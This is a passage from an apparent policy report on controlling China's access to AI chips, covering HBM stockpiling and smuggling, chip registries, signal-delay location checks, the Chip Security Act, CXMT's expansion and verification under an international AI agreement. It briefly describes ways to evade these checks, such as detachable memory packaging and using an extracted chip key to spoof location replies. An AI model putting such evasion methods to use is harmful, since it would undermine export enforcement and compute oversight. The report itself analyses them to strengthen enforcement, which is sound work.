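The exact figures are uncertain. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes, whereas AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung. Patel and colleagues also say Samsung's rush lasted a quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement. On either account, most of the stockpile came from sales that customs officers had no grounds to stop.

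A control on a small, storable part should therefore take effect on the day BIS announces it, with an exception only for goods already in transit. If suppliers need time to adjust, BIS could cap their shipments at the earlier monthly rate. BIS can also impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to individual companies, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Only three firms make nearly all HBM, so three letters might have been enough, but BIS would have had to send them before the months of press reports that alerted Chinese buyers to the coming control.

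After the ban, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited the gap in the rule for packaged memory by attaching Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove the stacks. The companies' revenues returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues think the practice stopped after they exposed it. The revenues are reasonable evidence about those companies, but little evidence about anyone who copied them.

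A better rule would restrict any package with more than a set amount of HBM unless the exporter could show that the processor needed it. AI Frontiers recommends warning chipmakers and packaging firms to watch for orders with more HBM than the processor needs. BIS could also compare the number of stacks a packaging firm receives with the number it ships in finished products. But when one package in five fails, a firm could claim that missing stacks were scrapped, so it would have to keep its rejects for inspection.

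### Registries and location checks

Most controls apply when an exporter ships a product and give officials little idea of where it goes next. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume officials can check the end user after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

A chip registry would record each accelerator's serial number, location and owner. Anyone who resold a chip would have to report the new owner, much as people do when they sell a car. If a chip were smuggled without a report, the last registered owner would have to explain where it had gone. Registration therefore works best when that owner has assets or a business that the government can reach.

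Inspectors can test a registry without counting everything. If a share f of the chips at a site is missing and an inspector picks k serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The sample needed is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. The operator must not be able to predict which chips the inspector will choose, or borrow chips from another site for the day.

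Location checks can cover the time between inspections. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to up to 100 kilometres of distance. A cautious inspector would allow 150, because radio links carry signals faster than fibre does. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds must then be within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that reply rules out Hainan in southern China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, because a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer.

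An operator can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the signal may have taken a detour or waited in a busy network. The method is also weak near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the reply came within about a millisecond, and just computing the signature might take that long.

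The key is the main weakness. Someone who extracted it from a smuggled chip could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer in the chip's place. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. By that standard, the control still works when a chip stops answering, as long as someone goes to look for the chip. But if repairs and faults kept 1 per cent of a million chips silent at any time, officials would have 10,000 chips to account for.

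Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. An accelerator in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in Beijing uses it remotely to train a model. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this through data centre licences, which depend on knowing who the centre's customers are.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

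By June the bill had become more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version for the House defence bill that gave the department a year and let it choose among several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a reliable company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, that it still controls all its chips
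- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Huizenga's text would let the department keep a record of each chip's location and user and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. It would not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the chip. It covers only products for data centres and allows a waiver if the requirements hurt American companies while foreign competitors sell large numbers of untracked chips.

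The second method is the weakest because it relies on the company that holds the chips to report honestly. An American headquarters is a limited safeguard, because the largest smuggling case of 2026 appears to have involved servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could make the chips, and the systems that rely on them, easier to attack. Any new remote connection carries some risk, but a switch that can disable a chip is much riskier than software that only reports its location on request. Huizenga's version of the bill also rules out measures that meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

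The Senate's defence bill included the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to enter the final package. The package was not yet law. The requirement Eastland describes, for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, is closer to Huizenga's version than to the original.

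If the act becomes law in December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines, the department would have to propose rules by September 2027 and finish them by December 2027. The requirement would cover chips exported before then only if someone moved them to another country or transferred them within one. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion, but Huizenga's text lets the department decide whether to require such reports.

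### Nvidia's own system

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

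The software began as an optional service for monitoring the health of data-centre chips, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes. The customer installs a program that reads data from each machine and sends it to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses signal delay to estimate location. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service does not mention this method.

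The program can also obtain a signed proof of identity from newer chips. According to NVIDIA, this works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper chips such as the H200. An H200 can still report its location, but this method can't confirm the chip's identity.

Fleet Intelligence still monitors just over 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement does not cover every foreign buyer, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia could withhold new chips from a customer that refused, which would matter a great deal while demand exceeds supply, but a smuggler who already has the chips can leave the software off.

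Honest buyers may cooperate if tracking gets them chips sooner. A vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about delays under the new licensing rules but would gladly install the software if it helped his customers get approval. In his text, Huizenga also asks officials to consider more flexible export rules for chips with tracking, which would give companies a reason to support tracking.

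### Recent cases and the enforcement budget

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In November 2025 it had indicted three Chinese nationals over a similar route through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. After the Super Micro case became public that March, two senators asked the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider licences for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China and for intermediaries in south-east Asia. Nvidia replied that it gives diverted systems no service or support, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according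 to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

BIS has a small budget for an agency that must enforce chip controls. In February 2026, AI Frontiers described the president's request of $303 million for BIS as a 60 per cent increase, which implies a budget of about $190 million at the time. The extra $114 million would buy about 4,200 H200s at the $27,000 that sellers in China reportedly asked. A single successful enforcement case could keep more chips than that from smugglers.

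Informants are a cheaper source of information than inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The bill still needed House approval, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of finding a report credible. A similar deadline might have helped in the Toshiba case, where Japanese officials were slow to seriously investigate an informant's letter.

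### Whether scarcity makes enforcement easier

A scarce part usually has few sellers and known buyers, which makes unusual orders easier to notice. But a ban also raises its price in the target country, and that attracts smugglers. Let C be what a smuggler pays for a stack, P its price in China, F the fine per stack and q the chance that officials catch the shipment. A smuggler who is caught loses the stack as well as paying the fine, so smuggling pays on average as long as

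q < (P − C) ÷ (P + F).

The table shows how high the chance of detection must be to remove the profit, using invented fines.

| Price in China | Fine of twice the purchase price | Fine of ten times the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the purchase price | 14% | 4% |
| 3 times | 40% | 15% |
| 5 times | 57% | 27% |

In late 2026 Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the outside price for HBM. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter of accelerator smuggling is detected. If HBM smuggling were detected at the same rate and the chips sold for three times the outside price, the smaller fine would not deter smugglers, but the larger one would. However, fines deter only people a court can reach. Smugglers who risk losing only the goods would still profit at that price unless officials caught two-thirds of the shipments.

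Scarcity outside China, by contrast, gives the maker other customers. Patel and colleagues explain that Samsung had HBM to sell to China in 2024 because it had failed to win business from Western accelerator makers. By 2026 it had sold all the HBM it could make and no longer needed Chinese buyers. A worldwide shortage also narrows the premium for smuggling, since a middleman can get a good price legally.

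Smuggling figures loosely fit the idea that enforcement is easier when there are few sellers. Epoch AI's highly speculative estimate for 2026 includes 80,000 Ascend 950DTs built with newly smuggled HBM. It assumes that each chip uses four large stacks, rather than the usual six to eight, and that a fifth of packages fail, which implies about 400,000 smuggled stacks (80,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8). The accelerators smuggled into China in 2025 contained perhaps 2 million stacks. Accelerators are also scarce and mostly made by Nvidia, but they pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies on the way to a data centre. Loose HBM stacks normally go straight from three makers to a short list of chip designers and packaging firms. Inspectors could cover most of the HBM trade by checking those firms' records, whereas the same number of inspectors could visit only a small share of the world's data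 centres.

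## Adjusting controls as the limiting stage changes

A control can lose its effect even without smuggling. The target can redesign its products to need less of the restricted input, or learn to make the input itself. Its supply of the input can also grow until another stage limits output, and then tightening the original restriction no longer reduces the number of chips it can make. Huawei has already designed one chip around the HBM shortage, CXMT is building the capacity to end the shortage, and logic could become the main limit around 2030.

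### Designing around HBM

Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for processing prompts (prefill), which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer (decoding). During prefill, the chip fetches each of the model's parameters once and uses it on many tokens (words or parts of words), whereas decoding requires fetching the parameters again for every new token.

Suppose that each parameter takes up one byte and that the chip performs two operations with it per token. If the chip processes n tokens together, it performs 2n operations for each byte it fetches. A chip that can perform C operations a second and fetch B bytes a second then keeps its arithmetic circuits busy only if

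n ≥ C/(2B).

Both versions of the Ascend 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 950PR fetches 1.6 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it has to process at least 313 tokens together to reach that speed. The 950DT fetches 4 trillion bytes a second and needs only 125 tokens. A prompt of several thousand tokens is well above both thresholds, so the 950DT's extra bandwidth adds little during prefill. When the chips generate an answer for a single user, they process one token at a time, and the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast.

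Huawei gives much the same reason for the design, and adds that recommendation systems in shopping and social media apps also need more arithmetic than bandwidth. The design makes sense even for a company that can buy HBM. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory, has about the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as the 950PR.

Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR's memory is a form of LPDDR, though it says CXMT may instead have designed something special for Huawei. If the memory is LPDDR, officials can't restore the control's effect by extending it to slower memory, because CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume.

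Huawei plans to repeat the approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026), the Ascend 960PR will follow in the third quarter of 2027 with a memory bandwidth of 2.4 trillion bytes a second, a quarter of the 960DT's. Epoch AI had seen no sign in Huawei's earlier plans that it would use anything but HBM after the 950PR. The 960PR's low bandwidth suggests it might, but Huawei hasn't said what memory the chip will use.

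### CXMT's expansion

CXMT runs three DRAM fabs, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. It is building another in Hefei and a larger one in Shanghai, which should reach volume production in 2027. It is also seeking money for a second fab in Beijing. Tom's Hardware says these projects could take CXMT past 600,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley expects 500,000 by 2028, or roughly 15 per cent of the world total, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

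Only a small part of this capacity makes HBM. The table shows the SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses and the total capacity they imply.

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

If CXMT kept HBM's share of its wafers at 8.6 per cent, it would have 43,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028. About four-fifths of the planned increase therefore comes from moving wafers out of ordinary DRAM rather than from new fabs. This strengthens the case for restricting the tools that connect and stack HBM dies, since CXMT could achieve most of the increase without more lithography machines.

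CXMT says the process it put into mass production in September gives at least 50 per cent more dies per wafer than the previous one, according to Global Times' *CXMT’s nine-month revenue surges over 700%* (2026). The HBM3 samples it sent to Huawei used the older process, so HBM won't benefit until CXMT moves it to the new process.

Other Chinese companies will add less. XMC, a Wuhan foundry, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. YMTC has set aside about half of its next fab for DRAM. Huawei will also have to share CXMT's output. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and plan to use it in products in 2027 if the trials succeed, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

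### How the memory shortage pays for it

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM to meet demand from AI companies. That has made ordinary DRAM scarcer, and CXMT sells it at very high prices. The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026) gives CXMT's results for the first nine months of 2026.

| Billions of yuan | January to September 2026 | Comparison |
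|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269 | 32 a year earlier |
| Profit for shareholders | 132 | Loss of 5 a year earlier |
| Cash from operations | 255 | 13 a year earlier |
| Cash held at the end of September | 285 | 52 at the end of 2025 |

CXMT's share sale in July, the largest in Asia that year, raised 58 billion to 67 billion yuan, depending on the report. Its ordinary business generated about four times as much cash in nine months. The HBM packaging plant that CXMT is building in Shanghai will cost at least 17 billion yuan, less than three weeks of that cash flow.

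The shortage has also made foreign companies interested in CXMT. The Wire China cites reports from February 2026 that Apple and Dell were considering buying its memory. American politicians have opposed such deals in the past, and the US government has labelled CXMT a Chinese military company. But only 3 per cent of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China and Hong Kong, so discouraging American buyers would cost it little revenue. Its Chinese customers would still pay prices that follow the world market.

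Falling prices would hurt CXMT more. Its shares had dropped 32 per cent from their August peak by the end of October, as investors worried about the AI boom. Even so, CXMT has 285 billion yuan in the bank and could keep building for some time after prices fell. Its progress in HBM now depends much more on tools, skill and yields than on money, and controls can still affect its access to tools.

### What the gap with Nvidia consists of

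Epoch AI treats Nvidia's lead in computing power as the product of how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more arithmetic its chips perform per gigabyte. The figures count only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, so the gap is much wider than it is for Huawei's whole output.

| Nvidia's advantage (times) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
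| **Total arithmetic** | **About 200** | **About 100** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71** | **32** |

The figures fit Epoch AI's view that chip performance is becoming Huawei's main constraint, but Epoch AI still assumes that HBM limits Huawei's output throughout the period. In one of its scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets at home, and its output rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Relaxing the HBM control because the memory gap had narrowed to a factor of 11 would therefore be a serious mistake.

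Design choices also affect the second part of the gap. The version of Huawei's 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has 96 gigabytes of HBM. The 960DT will have three times as much memory, 288 gigabytes, but only twice the arithmetic speed, so Huawei will get a third less arithmetic from each gigabyte. If Huawei kept the 950DT's ratio, Nvidia would get about 6 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei in 2028, instead of 9 times. But a chip with less memory for its arithmetic speed uses more logic per gigabyte, and Epoch AI notes that this could make SMIC's wafer supply the limit on output.

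The amount of memory Nvidia puts in each chip matters just as much. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of HBM, although reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If the chip had 512 gigabytes and ran at the same speed, Nvidia could make only half as many from its HBM supply, and the total gap would shrink to about 50 times even if China made no progress.

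### Epoch AI's scenario for 2030

Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei could produce in 2030 is rougher and deliberately optimistic. Epoch AI assumed that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, though some forecasts put the total at 1.4 million. It also assumed that 30 per cent of the 2 million go to HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Finally, it assumed that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and guessed that this chip would have 384 gigabytes of HBM and four times the 4-bit speed of the 960DT.

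On these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would still make about seven times as much. Huawei's total depends heavily on the guess that the 980 can do three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the 960DT. If the 980 only matched the 960DT, the same memory would support only 4 million to 6 million H100-equivalents.

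Logic dies might run out before memory does. The scenario requires roughly 3 million to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each with eight times the arithmetic speed of a 950. If SMIC's transistors become 20 per cent denser and each does as much work as now, each 980 needs as much silicon as 13 of the 950's dies. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, and with a fifth of packages failing, making that many 980s would take about 80,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 60,000 a month in 2026 for all its customers. Better circuit designs and fewer defects would lower the number of wafers needed, but SMIC would probably still have to expand considerably before Huawei could use all that memory.

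### Stacked logic and hybrid bonding

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits by stacking logic dies, and the same technique could help with memory. Data normally enters a logic die at its edges. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so larger dies are harder to supply with data. Placing memory directly on top of the logic allows connections across the whole surface. The Taiwanese company PieceMakers is trying to do this with ordinary DRAM, which could let some chips for running models do without HBM.

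Both kinds of stacking need hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts on dies directly, without solder, so far more connections fit in the same area. Epoch AI lists the tools for each step.

| Tool | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders that join whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonders that place single dies on a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
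| Alignment checks and inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Wafer thinning | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Partly |
| Etching of vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling of vertical connections | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

China can therefore buy most of what it needs to join two layers. Epoch AI expects the existing controls to matter more when Huawei tries to improve yields or add a third layer. The table supports this for extra layers, which need more vertical connections, but not for yields, because the inspection tools that help most with yields are not controlled.

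Chinese companies may already be stocking up on hybrid bonding machines. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so this is only weak evidence of demand for hybrid bonding.

There are reasons to wait before banning hybrid bonders. Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic in an Ascend until 2030, according to Epoch AI, and denser logic is of little use to a company short of memory. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 2028 and 2029 chips will use Huawei's "Tao architecture", but Huawei uses that name for a broad effort to reduce delays, so those chips may not have stacked logic. Flash memory makers also use hybrid bonders. A ban would bring more customers to Naura, which already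 has its own.

The case for acting early is stronger, because bonders that China buys before a ban will keep working after it. If a control takes two or three years to have much effect, governments would need to impose it by the end of 2027 to slow a chip planned for 2030. They could limit it to companies that make advanced logic or HBM, which would spare most other buyers. The United States would need cooperation from the Netherlands, where Besi is based, and Austria, where EV Group is based. It should agree the rule with them privately to avoid stockpiling like that before the HBM ban.

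### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Nvidia and other critics argue that controls push China to build the industry the controls are supposed to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire calls that claim patently false, and notes that chip companies gain from exaggerating China's progress when Washington limits their sales to chips only slightly better than China's. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he isn't a neutral judge either. But Huawei's published specifications support his view.

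Critics argue more convincingly that controls help Chinese suppliers improve by sending them customers. Epoch AI explains that controls move Chinese AI companies' work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults in Huawei's software and helps its engineers fix them. Soviet computer makers lacked this feedback. The Chinese chip designer Hygon says that domestic substitution now depends more on market demand than on government policy, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026).

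CSIS answers that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and China set its 2015 targets three years before the United States banned sales to ZTE. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and the equipment to make them, although the United States placed no controls on that equipment. This is good evidence that China would have tried to replace foreign chip tools even without controls, but weaker evidence of how quickly it would have progressed, because solar cells are much easier to make than chips.

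CSIS tested whether the controls sped up China's toolmaking by looking at research spending at the country's eight largest listed toolmakers. Spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, but its growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, the growth rate should have risen. But growth rates often fall as companies get larger, and the data end in 2024 and leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where controls may have had the most effect. CSIS accepts that the ZTE ban made China more determined to replace American suppliers, but argues that determination alone isn't enough to build working machines.

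McGuire's account of Huawei shows how large a setback controls can cause. In 2019, Huawei had TSMC make an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, he says, the company made no new AI chips until 2024, and the next one was less competitive than the 2019 chip had been.

The HBM ban has probably helped CXMT by giving it eager customers sooner, since few would want HBM3E from a company that has to discard most of what it makes if they could buy from SK Hynix instead. But CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, and ordinary DRAM funds its expansion. The controls on tools have made it harder for CXMT to serve those customers, so an HBM ban without tool controls would be the version most likely to backfire.

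A control can be worthwhile even if it speeds up substitution. Never restricting an input may keep the target dependent on it for longer, but that dependence doesn't reduce the target's computing power unless the government eventually uses it. The critics' argument is strongest for inputs that a government expects to have more need to restrict in a few years than it does now.

### A review procedure

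Officials can estimate when the limiting stage will change. Let R be the number of accelerators the next-scarcest input would allow, divided by the number the scarcest one allows. If supply of the scarcest input grows by a fraction g a year and supply of the other by h, the limit changes after

t = ln R ÷ ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)] years.

In 2026 SMIC's spare logic capacity could have supported about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese HBM supported about 0.12 million, so R, the ratio of the two, is about 13. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 implies that output using Chinese HBM grows 2.9-fold a year. If SMIC's advanced capacity grows by a third a year, as Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, logic becomes the limit after about 3.3 years, around the start of 2030. If phones and chips without HBM left Huawei only 40 per cent of that logic capacity, logic would become the limit in 2028.

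A control has to start before the change, by as long as it takes to have an effect. Controls on new fab tools take several years, so governments should decide in 2027 whether to tighten them for SMIC's advanced fabs. The review itself could work as follows:

1. Every June and December, officials recalculate how many accelerators each input allows, separately for chips with and without HBM.
2. They estimate t for the two scarcest inputs.
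3. If t is shorter than the time a new control needs, they draft the control and negotiate it with the governments whose companies supply the input.
4. They impose it when at least two independent indicators point to the same change.

The thresholds in the table are rough judgements that officials should revise as better data arrive.

| Indicator | Threshold | When to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
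| Price of HBM in China compared with outside | Below 1.5 times for two quarters | Every quarter | Check whether logic has become the limit |
| CXMT's wafers for HBM | Above 55,000 a month before the end of 2027 | June and December 2027 | Tighten controls on tools for connecting and stacking dies |
| Ascends without HBM | More than half of output in 2027 | January 2028 | Put more effort into controls on SMIC |
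| Accelerators that Chinese HBM allows | More than half the number that logic allows | Every June and December | Restrict tools and parts for SMIC's advanced fabs |
| Stacked logic in an Ascend | Samples, or a launch date before 2030 | Each September, after Huawei's annual conference | Impose the control on bonders at once |

No single indicator is enough, because each can change for other reasons. The price of HBM in China would also fall if smuggling increased, in which case the right response would be better enforcement. A product launch can also mislead, because it may reveal little about how much HBM China can make. *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the first data centre with Ascend 950DTs opened in November 2026 at a cost of 1 billion yuan. At 250,000 yuan a chip, that would pay for at most 4,000 of them.

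Officials should be slower to remove an old control than to add a new one. Once the supply of logic dies limits output, lifting the HBM ban might not increase the number of Ascend chips, but it would let Huawei replace Chinese HBM with faster stacks, making each chip more useful. It would also let CXMT move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, which the 950PR and its successors may need. A reasonable rule is to lift the ban on a generation of HBM only after Chinese makers have met nearly all domestic demand for that generation for a full year, at similar speed and cost.

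## Choosing what to monitor under an international agreement

Export controls don't need the target's consent, so governments have to apply them at stages where their own or their allies' firms dominate. Under an international agreement to limit AI, the monitored states would let inspectors into their own fabs and data centres. Which country leads at a stage would then matter much less, because China could open SMIC and CXMT to inspectors and the United States could open Micron. The aim would be to produce a count of computing power that rival governments trust.

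A count of chips under an international agreement has to be more complete than a control, because the chips it misses could all be in one secret data centre. The count may therefore fail if it misses a tenth of the world's chips, whereas a ban that blocks nine-tenths of a country's chip imports has mostly succeeded.

The binding stage is still useful, but now because counting the input in shortest supply puts the lowest ceiling on the number of accelerators. If Huawei has millions of spare logic dies, counting them reveals little about how many Ascends it makes. HBM is a better guide, because Huawei's supply is close to what it needs for the Ascends that use it.

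### Scoring the stages

The table scores each stage from 1 to 3 on five criteria, where 3 is best for inspectors. The scores are rough judgements.

| Stage | Few sites | Visible from outside | Output goes to AI | Low risk to trade secrets | Long warning time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab tools | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Logic fabs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| HBM plants | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
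| Packaging sites | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Data centres | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Chips are made at few sites by the standards of arms control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each sensitive good on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Data centres are far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

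Fabs are hard to hide, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments already have the technology to spot new ones under construction. HBM plants score lower because they often belong to complexes that also make ordinary DRAM, and satellite images can't show how much of each a complex produces.

Inspectors could learn valuable secrets inside a fab, but they may be able to monitor its output from outside. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh large vehicles leaving the site and X-ray some of them. HBM stacks are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors at a memory plant would have to open boxes.

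Warning time is the delay between a diversion and the moment when the hidden supply can do a forbidden amount of computing. It is years for a lithography machine, about five months for a memory wafer, and perhaps a day for chips already in a data centre.

HBM plants score highest, but only narrowly, and the equal weights are arbitrary. If warning time counted double, fab tools would tie with them at 13 points. Data centres score lowest, but an agreement can't leave them out because they hold the chips that already exist.

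### What HBM's customers imply

The score for HBM depends heavily on who buys it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value. They used a similar share of the world's CoWoS packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic.

Nearly everything an inspector counted at a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plant would be for AI chips. At an advanced logic fab, most wafers would be for phones and other products, and the inspector would have to distinguish them from the wafers for AI chips. The purchase records of just four companies would also cover most of the world's HBM.

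The memory supply that Epoch AI leaves unassigned is too large to ignore. A tenth of the 47 million stacks that Nvidia's chips needed in 2026 would be enough for almost 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The unassigned supply can include parts for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track and for Chinese accelerators, so a gap of this size isn't proof of cheating. An inspectorate would have to trace those parts to particular buyers.

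### What the main proposals monitor

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They divided verification into three tasks: making sure monitored sites follow the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding sites that nobody has declared. The table shows how many of the eight proposals include each of several main measures.

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
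|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared data centres | 7 |
| A registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite searches for hidden sites | 6 |
| Monitoring of electricity use | 5 |
| Inspections of chip fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 |

The proposals focus mostly on sites that states have already declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail. They count a brief mention the same as a detailed plan, so their comparison is more useful for seeing what the proposals omit than for judging how good they are.

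The proposals differ largely because they are meant to verify different rules. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in two years, and 10,000 could do it in little more than a day. The draft therefore requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility.

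To keep new chips from going untracked, MIRI's draft agreement would have inspectors monitor the production of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly easily, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' reason for the difference is that AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep making them for much longer.

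Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on data centres, because they want to verify rules about particular models, data and code. They describe six ways to check what chips are doing:

- security features inside the chips
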